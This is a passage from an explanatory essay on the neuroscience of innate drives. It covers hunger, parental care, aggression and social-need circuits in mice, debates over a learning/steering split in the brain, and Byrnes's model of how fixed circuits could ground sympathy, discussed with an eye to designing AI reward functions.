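| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
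| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The cortex in this broad sense has 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures, but only an intermediate number of clusters. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) report in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* that neurons make up the largest share of cells in the cerebellum and the smallest in the hindbrain. The cerebellum nonetheless has relatively few types of neurons.

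Other results from Yao and colleagues fit the division less well. Clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are more alike than those in the cortex, so their larger number partly reflects finer distinctions between cells. A single area of cortex also contains more clusters than many single nuclei (compact groups of neurons) in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The deep regions have high totals because they contain many small nuclei with different cells. The thalamus has few clusters, although Chen and Macosko include it among the regions with the greatest diversity.

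The amygdala is a larger problem for the proposed boundary. Byrnes assigns it to the learning subsystem, but Yao and colleagues found that neurons in its striatum-like part closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus, and that both regions contain neuron types found mostly in one sex. Judged by its cells, this part of the amygdala looks at least as much like the controller as like the learner.

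Even a perfect count of cell types would support the theory only indirectly. Cells are clustered by which genes are active, which doesn't establish what a cell computes or whether its connections change with experience. A cortex with few cell types could still hold innate content in its pattern of connections, and many brainstem types may serve swallowing or breathing rather than reward. The counts show that the genome builds the two parts differently, as one would expect if one part learns and the other doesn't, but there could be other explanations.

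Chen and Macosko's paper is also not independent evidence. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing. The paper had not been peer reviewed when they posted it. The atlases are better evidence because both teams published them before this argument was made, and for other purposes.

### Innate wiring in the cortex

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known case against giving learning such a large role in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Many animals do complicated things soon after birth, before they have had time to learn them. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that AI researchers exaggerate the importance of learning. The genome is far too small to encode every connection in a large brain, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck, so it must contain compact rules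 for building circuits.

Zador described an experiment on such rules in an interview, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024). His group trained an artificial network to recognise images, then trained a much smaller network to predict the strength of the connection between any two units in the first. This compressed the description of the large network by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A new network built from the compressed description did almost as well as the original without any training, and it was better at learning new tasks.

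Byrnes replies that Zador discusses learning in the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might be completely different in this respect. A foal can walk within hours of birth because of circuits in its brainstem and spinal cord, which is consistent with Byrnes's theory. This answers the argument from newborn animals, but not the one from the compression experiment. If a short set of rules can describe a network that recognises images, the genome's small size does not prove that the cortex starts out empty. But the experiment shows only that evolution could have stored skills this way, not that it did. Zador also concedes that people are an exception to much of what he says about animals.

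Genes do organise the cortex. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove altered the supply of FGF8, a signalling protein, in the brains of mouse embryos. The protein normally comes from the front of the developing cortex. Extra FGF8 there pushed the whisker area backwards, and a second source at the back produced a partial duplicate of the whisker map. The cerebellum isn't perfectly uniform either. In *A transcriptomic atlas of mouse cerebellar cortex comprehensively defines cell types*, Kozareva, Martin and colleagues (2021) found that its Purkinje neurons, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, differ considerably from region to region.

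Byrnes can accept all of this, because the positions of areas and the properties of their cells are architecture, not content. But the distinction is harder to draw if the architecture is detailed enough. A whisker map contains information about the animal's body, even if the animal still has to learn what a touch on each whisker means. An unlearned social judgement in the cortex would be strong evidence against the theory. An example would be a circuit that recognised an angry face in an animal that had never seen one.

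### Learning in the hypothalamus and brainstem

The controller is not completely fixed. When a mouse keeps winning fights, connections in its hypothalamus strengthen and it becomes more aggressive. The superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, keeps its maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned, and corrects them when an animal wears prism glasses.

Byrnes calls these changes "idiosyncratic mutable variables". He means that a fixed program can keep a running score, as a video game does, without being a general learner. The mouse's circuit in effect adjusts one number, a count of victories. He guesses that aligning the maps might take about eight such numbers. A learning algorithm may adjust millions, and would probably work better with more. Chen and Macosko make a similar comparison when they discuss how puberty and body fat change the strength of competing drives.

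This distinction is useful because researchers can test it. They could count how many independent things experience can change in a circuit in the hypothalamus. Byrnes says every case he has looked at falls clearly on one side, but he allows for a grey area in principle. So far he has discussed only a few examples.

### Rival accounts of emotion and reward

Byrnes divides the brain by what each part computes, not by when it evolved. Critics often think any division between lower instincts and higher intelligence repeats an old mistake. In the 1960s MacLean, who later worked on the hamster study, proposed a "triune brain" with a reptilian core, a limbic system for emotion and a rational neocortex, each added later in evolution than the one before. Biologists have since rejected this history. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes agrees that it is wrong and says that the earliest vertebrates already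 had simple versions of both his subsystems. Even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body, and they send smells both there and to a separate region for innate reactions.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a prominent critic of the triune brain, raises a more serious objection to this picture. According to her theory of constructed emotion, the brain constructs each episode of fear or anger from signals about the body, the current situation and concepts the person has learned, rather than by triggering an innate circuit. In a 2012 review of brain imaging studies, Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues found no region consistently and specifically tied to a single emotion.

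Byrnes can accept part of this, since he doesn't expect innate circuits to match English emotion words one to one, and he thinks learned concepts contribute to every adult feeling. Small, intermingled groups of cells in the hypothalamus would also be hard to separate with brain imaging. Chen and Macosko cite patients in whom electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair or shame. Barrett could answer that the stimulation produced a raw unpleasant feeling, which the patients then interpreted with concepts they already had.

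The proposal depends on how much is innate. Barrett accepts that babies feel pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or agitated, from birth. Byrnes needs much more to be innate, including specific signals behind sympathy, play and the wish for approval. If Barrett is right, research on innate circuits would explain why people feel good or bad but would reveal little about why they care for one another.

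Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, has no separate reward signal. An agent's preferences are part of its model of what it expects to observe, and it acts to make its observations match that model. Suppose the rat in the maze is built to expect cheese with probability 0.9 and an empty floor with probability 0.1. Each outcome's score is the natural logarithm of its probability, about −0.1 for cheese and −2.3 for an empty floor, so the rat chooses the arm with the cheese. The rat also favours actions that reduce its uncertainty, so it needs no separate curiosity drive.

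Active inference changes the mathematics more than the problem. Something still has to make the rat expect cheese rather than an empty floor, and change that expectation once the rat has eaten. If the genome does this, the innate expectations serve as a reward function, and researchers would still want to know how the brain sets them. But active inference does challenge the idea of a boundary between learner and controller. If preferences and beliefs belong to one model that extends through the whole brain, there may be no separate controller to study by itself.

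### How strict the division has to be

In the strict version of this division, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain no innate content, and the hypothalamus and brainstem do no large-scale learning. In the graded version, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum do most of the learning and the hypothalamus and brainstem hold most of the innate content, with exceptions on both sides. Byrnes holds something close to the strict version, although he wouldn't be surprised by minor exceptions. The evidence supports the graded version much better. Studies of rewired ferrets, cell counts and hamsters without a neocortex all suggest a large difference between the two parts, but none of them shows that the cortex has no innate content.

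The argument about which to study first needs only the graded version of this division. It requires that someone could build a capable learner without human social drives. A few innate biases in the cortex would not prevent that unless intelligence depended on them.

Copying human drives into an AI is more demanding, because it matters where the exceptions to this division are. If nearly everything innate about compassion is in the hypothalamus and brainstem, a good account of those regions would give designers most of what they need. If much of it is in the amygdala or in genetically patterned parts of the cortex, they could copy the hypothalamus faithfully and still get a system that doesn't care about people. Some innate content in the cortex would make one of Byrnes's hardest problems easier, though, because a fixed circuit could respond to a rough inborn category for "another person"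 instead of relying entirely on concepts formed after birth.

Zador rejects learning from scratch but still wants to study drives. He told Middlebrooks that animals are expert at balancing hunger, danger, sex and social needs, and that nobody knows how to give machines the same ability. He considers this the most fundamental of three things that AI could learn from biology. He is more interested in how animals trade off their goals than in which goals they have, whereas Byrnes wants to know the specific rules behind human kindness. On the graded view, both projects make sense, but either may require studying the cortex too.

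## How hardwired circuits calculate drives

To reverse-engineer a drive, researchers have to find out which signals reach a circuit, what rule turns them into an urge, and which other brain areas receive the result. Nobody has done this completely for any drive in a mammal. Hunger comes closest, and studies in mice have made substantial progress on parental care, aggression and the need for company.

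### How researchers study an innate circuit

In the hypothalamus, neurons with opposite effects often sit next to one another, so an electrode excites many kinds of cell at once. Modern experiments avoid this by using genes that are active in only one kind of cell. Researchers breed mice in which those cells make a particular enzyme, then inject a harmless virus carrying a gene that works only where the enzyme is present.

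In optogenetics, the added gene makes a light-sensitive protein. Light from an implanted fibre then makes the cells fire or, with a different protein, silences them. If making the cells fire causes a mouse to eat when it has no other reason to, their activity is enough to cause eating. If silencing them stops a hungry mouse from eating, the mouse needs their activity to eat.

Light can force cells to fire in patterns that never occur naturally, so researchers also record what the cells do without stimulation. They add a protein that glows when a neuron is active. In fibre photometry, an optical fibre collects the total glow from one kind of cell, while a miniature microscope on the animal's head can distinguish single cells. To trace connections, researchers use a modified rabies virus, which travels backwards from a neuron to the cells that send it signals, and fluorescent labels, which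 show where the neuron's own fibres go.

### Hunger

AgRP neurons are named after agouti-related peptide, one of the substances they release. They lie in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, and become more active when an animal fasts. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that switching on only 800 of them made untrained mice eat voraciously within minutes. The stimulation made them eat rather than drink.

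AgRP neurons respond to food before a mouse starts eating it. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded these neurons with fibre photometry. When they gave a fasted mouse a pellet of chow, the signal fell by 37% within five minutes, and 96% of that fall came before the first bite. Neuroscientists had thought that AgRP neurons mainly sensed hormones in the blood: ghrelin from an empty stomach, which excites them, and leptin from body fat, which inhibits them. If so, their activity should have fallen slowly as the meal was digested.

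How much AgRP neuron activity fell depended on both the food and whether the mouse had fasted. Peanut butter reduced activity by 54% in fasted mice and 24% in fed ones. Chow had almost no effect on fed mice, and a rubber stopper had little effect on fasted ones. AgRP neurons therefore combine information about the body with an estimate of what the animal is about to eat.

Part of that estimate seems to be innate, because the signal fell on the first trial with chocolate, which the mice had never eaten before. Their response to chow on the first trial is weak evidence, because they ate chow every day. By the fourth trial with chocolate, the time constant of the response (the time it takes to complete about 63% of the change) had dropped from 40 seconds to 17, which suggests that the mice had also learned something.

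These recordings were puzzling because the neurons that cause eating go quiet just before eating starts. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to stimulate these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then switched off the light and brought in food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off at about 30 minutes. Waiting half an hour before offering the food weakened the effect only modestly. Mice that had learned to press a lever for food pressed it 223 times on average, compared with 28 presses of a lever that did nothing.

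The team repeated the test with neurons that cause thirst. Stimulating these while water was available produced about 508 licks, compared with 3 in control mice, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking. The hunger and thirst circuits handle time differently, even though the two drives seem to pose similar engineering problems. Researchers who have worked out one drive therefore can't assume that another follows the same rule.

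The lasting effect of AgRP neurons seems to depend on neuropeptides, small proteins that often act more slowly than ordinary transmitters. AgRP neurons release a fast transmitter, GABA, and two neuropeptides, AgRP itself and neuropeptide Y. Krashes, Shah and colleagues (2013) found in *Rapid versus delayed stimulation of feeding by the endogenously released AgRP neuron* that GABA and neuropeptide Y act quickly, while AgRP acts after a delay. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* identifies neuropeptide Y as the signal that keeps a mouse eating after the neurons stop firing. In *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions of AgRP*, mice without neuropeptide Y did not eat more during the first hour of stimulation. After that they ate more, but still less than normal mice.

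AgRP neurons also anticipate hunger. In the preprint *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) took food away from mice at the start of the night, when mice normally eat most. AgRP activity rose within an hour, before ghrelin, leptin or insulin levels changed significantly. The researchers traced much of this rise to a group of neurons in the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus. Those neurons became more active when food disappeared and less active when it returned, and silencing them made mice eat less over the long term. The researchers think the neurons carry a prediction based on the animal's surroundings, perhaps prompted by a failed search for food. If so, the hunger circuit may depend on something the animal has learned.

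Other needs can also influence the circuit. In *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice*, cooling the cage floor from 30°C to 14°C rapidly raised AgRP activity. This makes sense because a cold mouse burns more energy, and it means a full description of hunger has to include temperature.

Researchers still disagree about how hunger motivates an animal. Chen and colleagues concluded from the 2016 experiments that AgRP activity is itself reinforcing and makes food more rewarding. The review *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* describes the opposite view, that the activity is unpleasant and animals learn to do whatever ends it. Either mechanism could make a mouse look for food, but anyone copying the drive into a reward function would need to know whether to reward or punish the learner for being hungry.

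### A formula for reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a formula for how a bodily need could produce the reward r. They describe the state of the body at time t as a list of measurements, H_t, such as blood sugar, temperature and the concentration of salt in the blood. Each measurement has a set point, the level that the body tries to maintain. The drive D is a measure of how far the body is from its set points:

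D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is one measurement, hᵢ* is its set point, and the sum covers all the measurements. The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive rises with the size of the deficit. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

If n is 4 and m is 2, then D for a single need is the square of the deficit. A rat that is 6 units short of energy has a drive of 36. If it eats a piece of cheese worth 2 units, its drive falls to 16, so r = 36 − 16 = 20. If it had been only 2 units short, the same cheese would have given r = 4 − 0 = 4. If it had already been at its set point, the cheese would have pushed it 2 units too high, giving r = 0 − 4 = −4.

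Now suppose the hungry rat is also 6 units short of water. Its drive before eating is the square root of 6⁴ + 6⁴, or about 50.9. Afterwards it is the square root of 4⁴ + 6⁴, or about 39.4. The cheese now gives a reward of only 11.5, because thirst makes food less attractive. Keramati and Gutkin chose this family of formulas partly because animals behave this way. Hunger, for example, reduces interest in sex.

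The formula also links reward to survival. If future rewards counted fully, the rewards along any path would add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because every value in between would be added once and subtracted once. A rat that nearly starved and then recovered would earn as much as one that ate regularly. When the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, the two rats no longer earn the same. Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward then also keeps the discounted total of the drive as low as possible.

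Food rewards real animals before digestion has changed their bodies, so Keramati and Gutkin replace the food's actual effect with an estimate based on its taste and smell. They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. Animals that received the water in their mouths readily pecked a new key, but animals that received it through a tube into the stomach did not, although the same amount of water quenched their thirst either way. The estimate can be wrong. For example, animals will work for saccharin even though it has no calories, presumably because it tastes like food that does.

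This theory is close to what Byrnes means by an answer to the reward question, since it specifies a number for each outcome. It can explain results it was not designed for. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine signals that depend on whether an animal lacks salt. But nobody has shown that any circuit calculates D. The response of fed mice to peanut butter does not easily fit the basic formula, in which extra food is punishing to an animal at its set point. Either those mice were still below their set point, or palatability adds to reward separately. The formula also applies only to needs that have a set point, and it isn't obvious what the set point for parental love or rivalry would be.

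### Parental care

Most virgin female laboratory mice care for pups they encounter, while most virgin males attack them. Males switch from attacking pups to caring for them around the time their own young would be born. Both sexes therefore seem to have a circuit for parental care that the animal's state can switch on or off.

In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that were active when mice cared for pups. These neurons make the neuropeptide galanin. When the researchers killed many of them, mothers, fathers and virgin females became much worse at looking after pups. Activating the neurons with light made virgin males stop attacking pups and groom them instead.

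In 2018, Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found that mostly separate groups of galanin neurons send fibres to different parts of the brain. Stimulating the fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps to produce innate actions, increased grooming. Stimulating the fibres to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups. Stimulating the fibres to the medial amygdala reduced the mice's interest in other adults. The circuit therefore produces a movement, a motivation and a change of attention through separate channels. The barrier result is the most relevant to reward because it shows what a mouse will do to reach a pup.

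Hormones help determine when the circuit responds. Rachida Ammari, Kohl and colleagues reported in 2023 that oestradiol and progesterone alter the galanin neurons during pregnancy. When they removed the receptors for these hormones from the neurons, pregnancy no longer made the mice more parental. This shows why mothers treat pups differently than virgins do, but researchers have not yet described how the sight, smell and sound of a pup combine to activate the neurons. Galanin also marks several types of cell in the preoptic area, so some of these results may combine the effects of different circuits.

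### Aggression

Aggression in male mice depends on a small area at the lower outer edge of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Using light to stimulate neurons there that have a particular oestrogen receptor makes a mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. As the light gets stronger, the mouse goes from sniffing an intruder to mounting it and then to attacking it. But researchers who recorded single cells found very few that were active specifically during attacks.

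Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted a mathematical model to recordings from six male mice as they met other mice. The model summarised the activity of all the recorded cells with seven or eight numbers, and it used no data on when the mice attacked. One of those numbers changed much more slowly than the others, with a time constant of more than 100 seconds in some mice. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 when a mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 when it mounted the intruder and 0.82 when it attacked.

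A simple equation shows what a long time constant does. Let x be the level of the slow number and τ its time constant:

dx/dt = input − x/τ

When the input stops, x decays. If τ is 100 seconds, 82% of x remains after 20 seconds. If τ is 5 seconds, only 2% remains. Three brief provocations, 20 seconds apart and each adding 1 to x, would raise it to 1, then 1.82, then 2.49 in the slow case, but barely above 1 in the fast case. A mouse with slow decay stays angry between provocations and gets angrier with each new one.

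Mathematicians call this arrangement an approximate line attractor. The population's activity behaves like a ball in a long, nearly level gully. If pushed up the side, the ball soon rolls back, but a push along the gully moves it to a new place, where it stays for a while.

The recordings alone couldn't show whether the neurons in this area produce the pattern themselves or follow a slow signal from another region. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this in mice whose heads were held still under a microscope. These mice could not fight, but watching other mice fight produced a similar pattern in many of the same cells. The researchers then removed the fighting mice, picked the five cells that contributed most to the slow number, and stimulated them with two-second pulses of light 20 seconds apart. Activity built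 up from pulse to pulse and levelled off after the third. When they stimulated five cells that contributed to a faster number, activity returned to its starting point after each pulse. Stimulating randomly chosen cells changed neither number.

This is unusually direct evidence that a hypothalamic circuit can store a running total. It also fits Byrnes's idea that innate circuits keep a few adjustable numbers rather than learning in general. But the stimulation did not visibly change the restrained mice's behavior, so the experiment shows that the cells hold the signal but not that changing it makes a mouse more aggressive.

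Nair and colleagues found no line attractor in the nearby preoptic area while male mice mated. Many cells there responded quickly to specific actions, such as mounting. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a line attractor in females that tracks their willingness to mate. It appears and disappears with the oestrous cycle. A hormone can therefore change how long a circuit retains its inputs, as well as how strongly it responds to them.

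### The need for company

*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether mice have a need for company that works like hunger. The researchers separated adult sisters who had lived together, kept each alone for up to five days, then reunited them and measured how much they interacted over ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more contact they sought. After five days of isolation, an hour together was enough to satisfy the need.

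The researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, which is in the same part of the hypothalamus as the parenting neurons. "Isolation" neurons were active when a mouse was alone and went quiet when a companion arrived. "Reunion" neurons did the reverse. Food deprivation and physical restraint activated neither group. Tracing showed that reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons. Most reunion neurons release GABA, an inhibitory neurotransmitter, so they probably switch the isolation neurons off.

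Switching on isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided a chamber where light activated these neurons, as if the activity were unpleasant. Stimulating the neurons before a reunion increased contact afterwards, and longer stimulation increased it more. Silencing them reduced contact. Switching on reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less contact, and the mice preferred the chamber where this happened. But silencing reunion neurons did not make mice seek more contact. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have silenced too few of the cells, or that another mechanism also signals when a mouse has had enough contact.

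As in the parenting circuit, the isolation neurons' outputs to different areas have different effects. Stimulating their fibres to the lateral habenula, an area involved in unpleasant experiences, made mice avoid a place but didn't make them more sociable. Stimulating the fibres to the arcuate nucleus suppressed eating. Oxytocin neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus contributed to the search for contact. Reunion triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.

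The main input was touch. Blind mice and mice that could not detect certain pheromones showed a normal need for company. Mice separated by a perforated divider could hear and smell their sisters, but they became about as lonely as mice kept alone. When the researchers weakened the sense of touch with a drug, mice took longer to have their fill of company. Isolated mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and 30 trips through the cloth tunnel reduced their later interest in other mice. The cloth quietened more than 90% of the recorded isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the recorded reunion neurons.

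A piece of cloth can therefore partly satisfy a mouse's social need, much as saccharin can partly pass for food, because the circuit responds to a cue that has usually signaled the presence of other mice. This finding may not generalize, since the cloth recordings included only 15 isolation neurons and 27 reunion neurons, all the mice were female, and a second common strain showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. Still, the study shows what raises a simple social drive, what lowers it, and whether each feels good or bad, which is most of what a designer would want to know.

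### What these experiments leave out

Most of the experiments change one thing at a time, but a reward function has to cover every situation. The AgRP recordings compare several foods in two states of the body, which is more than most studies do. They still don't show how a half-hungry, cold and frightened mouse would respond to a familiar food in a strange place. Researchers would have to vary many inputs together to find the full rule.

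Much of that rule concerns conflicts between drives. Isolation suppresses eating, but nobody knows how much loneliness it takes to cancel a given amount of hunger. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* that the preoptic area and the aggression area send fibres to each other, and that both receive signals from a region that influences mating, aggression and maternal behaviour. Studying each circuit separately may therefore miss how a mouse chooses between fighting and mating.

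Neuropeptides are hard to detect with the usual tools. A calcium signal shows that a neuron is active but not which substances it releases. A wiring map would also miss much of their effect, because neuropeptides can reach cells that have no direct connection to the neuron. This limitation matters because the hunger and isolation neurons both go quiet soon after the animal finds what it needs, while the urge continues for many minutes. Some other process must store the size of the need in the meantime, and researchers have not identified it in the social circuit.

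Removing a circuit can also be misleading. In 2005 Serge Luquet, Richard Palmiter and colleagues killed AgRP neurons in mice of different ages. Adults stopped eating, but mice that lost the neurons soon after birth grew up and ate fairly normally. An adult mouse needs these neurons, but a developing brain can produce hunger without them. Identifying the cells an adult depends on may therefore not show what the genome requires for the drive.

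Researchers can already measure how good or bad an experience is for a mouse using place preference, lever pressing and dopamine release. But they still lack a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's for a social drive, with numbers estimated from the activity of the neurons.

### From mice to people

The evidence that these findings apply to people is much stronger for hunger than for social drives. Children born without working leptin are constantly hungry, and injections of the hormone bring their appetite close to normal. People with damaging mutations in MC4R, the receptor through which AgRP influences appetite, tend to become severely obese. Tumours in the hypothalamus, and operations to remove them, often cause uncontrollable overeating. People therefore depend on much the same hunger circuit as mice, although nobody has recorded AgRP neurons in a person looking at a meal.

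In 2025 John Tadross, Lukas Steuernagel and colleagues published an atlas of the human hypothalamus based on 433,369 cells, which they sorted into 452 types. Most of the neuron types had close counterparts in mice. But even in the hunger system, the neurons that oppose AgRP neurons differed considerably between the species, as did the levels of some receptors that obesity drugs act on. As with the mouse atlases, knowing a cell's type doesn't establish what the cell computes.

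Evidence about human aggression comes mostly from brain surgery and disease. In 2002 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a patient with Parkinson's disease who became suddenly aggressive when surgeons stimulated the back of the hypothalamus, and calmed down when they stopped. In mice, a different area, the ventromedial hypothalamus, controls attack. In a case published in 2010, stimulating that area in a patient being treated for obesity caused a panic attack. This is consistent with findings in mice, where neurons in the upper part of the same structure produce fear.

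Damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus can even cause aggression in people, whereas silencing the aggression neurons in mice stops attacks. In 1969 Alexander Reeves and Fred Plum described a young woman with a tumour that had destroyed this region. She overate and attacked people. The tumour had destroyed many kinds of cell, including some that may normally restrain aggression, so her case doesn't contradict the mouse experiments. Human lesions are weak evidence about a circuit in which neighbouring cells do different things.

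The best human evidence on the need for company comes from brain scans. In 2020 Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues kept 40 volunteers alone for ten hours on one day and without food for ten hours on another. After isolation, pictures of people socialising activated a dopamine-rich part of the midbrain, similar to the way pictures of food did after fasting. This supports the comparison between loneliness and hunger, but that part of the midbrain receives the drive rather than calculating it. A typical scan averages over cubes of tissue two or three millimetres wide, which is far too coarse to separate isolation neurons from reunion neurons. The same limit applies to scans of parents looking at their children.

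Mice and humans may differ more in the inputs to these neurons than in the neurons themselves. Male mice recognise one another largely by pheromones. They need the gene Trpc2 for this, and the human version no longer works. People can be lonely on a crowded train despite plenty of bodily contact, and can take comfort in a letter. Even if the human preoptic area contains the same two groups of neurons, touch alone can't explain when they switch on and off.

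## How a fixed circuit could respond to other people's feelings

Suppose Anna's friend Ben texts her that he has burned his hand on a pan. She winces and feels bad for him. A mouse's need for company depends largely on touch, but Anna can't touch, see or hear Ben. The message affects her only because she has learned to read, knows who Ben is and knows what burns are like. Byrnes nevertheless thinks that an innate circuit in her hypothalamus or brainstem helps make the thought of his injury unpleasant.

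### The symbol grounding problem

According to Byrnes's theory, the cortex forms its concepts from scratch and stores them without labels. Anna's experiences and chance details of wiring determine which cells represent Ben in her brain, and different cells would represent him in her sister's. The genome therefore can't contain an instruction to connect the "Ben is in pain" cells to a circuit that produces negative reward.

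Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, meaning the question of how a fixed circuit can respond to concepts that form only after birth. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the term in 1990 for the broader question of how symbols inside a mind or machine get their meaning.

The layout of the cortex helps a little, because the genome can wire the brain to send sounds to one area and images to another. But Anna may react very differently to "Ben burned his hand" and "Ben's landlord burned his hand", even though both contain the same kinds of information.

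Learning alone doesn't solve the problem either. A learner could connect the thought of Ben's pain to an unpleasant reaction if earlier signals had marked that reaction as correct. But Anna's pain nerves don't fire when Ben burns his hand. If she learned only from what happens to her own body, she should conclude that his burns don't matter.

### Learned predictors

Byrnes proposed a solution in 2024 in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. One of its main parts is a kind of learned predictor that he calls a "thought assessor" because it evaluates whatever the animal is thinking about. He uses the fear of spiders as an example.

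He assumes that the midbrain contains a crude innate detector for small skittering things, which triggers a jolt of arousal. A predictor, probably in the amygdala or a nearby part of the striatum, receives signals from many cortical cells and learns to anticipate the jolt. Let xᵢ be the activity of cortical cell i, wᵢ the strength of its connection to the predictor, y the innate reaction and η the learning rate. A simple version of the predictor's output p, and of the rule for changing each connection, is:

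p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

change in wᵢ = η(y − p)xᵢ

The genome only has to specify what y is and where p goes. It doesn't have to identify the cells that will represent spiders, because learning strengthens the connections from whichever cells are active when the jolt occurs. The predictor's output can trigger the reaction by itself, so a cobweb or the word "spider" can make someone nervous.

A predictor that feeds into the reward function differs from ordinary learned value. In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes points out that a person who felt real displeasure only at the sight of a spider could solve the problem by closing her eyes, and would soon learn that an unseen spider is harmless. With such a predictor, the thought of a hidden spider produces real negative reward, so she keeps wanting to get away from it.

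### From Ben's burn to Anna's reward

Now suppose Ben burns his hand in Anna's kitchen, cries out and looks up at her. Byrnes's sketch implies the following steps:

1. Ben's voice and face activate crude innate detectors in Anna's brainstem. These switch on a signal, probably in her hypothalamus, that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species.
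2. The detectors also trigger an orienting reflex. Anna's eyes and attention turn to Ben, and her previous thoughts give way to thoughts about him.
3. For a fraction of a second, the flag reduces her attention to her own body. The part of her cortex that represents bodily feelings normally has to match signals from her body. Without that constraint, it settles on whatever feeling best fits the rest of her thoughts, which in this case is pain.
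4. A predictor that has learned from Anna's own pains and disappointments responds to this representation with a signal for displeasure.
5. Because the flag is on, circuits in the hypothalamus register the displeasure as someone else's.
6. Another circuit converts that signal into reward. Its sign depends on whether Anna regards Ben as a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on how strongly his presence arouses her.

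Byrnes presents the last two steps as diagrams. A simple formula with the same behaviour is:

r = c × a × f × p

Here c is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off. Arousal, a, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with this person. The friend-or-enemy setting, f, runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to 1 for a close friend, and p is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. If Ben's burn gives p = −5, a is 0.8 and f is 1, Anna gets a reward of −4. If Ben were her enemy and f were −1, his pain would give her a reward of +4.

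The flag has its own learned predictor, so thinking about Ben can switch it on even when he is somewhere else. This is how a text message can set off the same sequence.

The sketch implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. Anna's hypothalamus has innate signals for pain, arousal and body temperature, so a fixed circuit can use a prediction about any of these. She can also imagine that Ben is looking at a saxophone, but her hypothalamus has no innate way to use that information.

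### Why the learning has to stop

The third and fourth steps depend on a switch that turns learning off. Suppose only three cortical cells matter, one for "burn", one for "me" and one for "Ben", and each has an activity of 1 when its concept is in use. Anna has burned herself several times, with y = −10 each time. The predictor's weights start at zero and end up at −5 for "burn" and −5 for "me". When she thinks about Ben's burn, "burn" and "Ben" are active, so the output is −5 + 0 = −5, based on what the predictor learned from her own burns.

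The spillover wouldn't last if the predictor kept learning. Each time Anna saw Ben burn himself, her own body would be fine, so y would be 0 and the predictor would correct its mistake. With enough examples of her burns and his, the weights would approach −3.3 for "burn", −6.7 for "me" and +3.3 for "Ben". Her own burns would still give −10, but his would give 0.

Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while Anna is paying attention to her own body. When the flag draws her attention away, the learning rate η falls to zero. The predictor still produces an output, but it can't learn that Ben's injuries are harmless to her. He suggests that acetylcholine, a transmitter involved in attention, may help control this, but he doesn't claim to know the mechanism.

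He says he is less confident in the later parts of the sketch. He considers the innate detectors and learned predictors very secure and feels "pretty good" about the shifts of attention, but he calls the specific social drives speculative and oversimplified. A third version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still relies on visual detectors in the superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that control attention and learning rates.

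### Sympathy reward

In his 2025 essays, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, based on how Anna regards the other person and whether that person is thinking about her.

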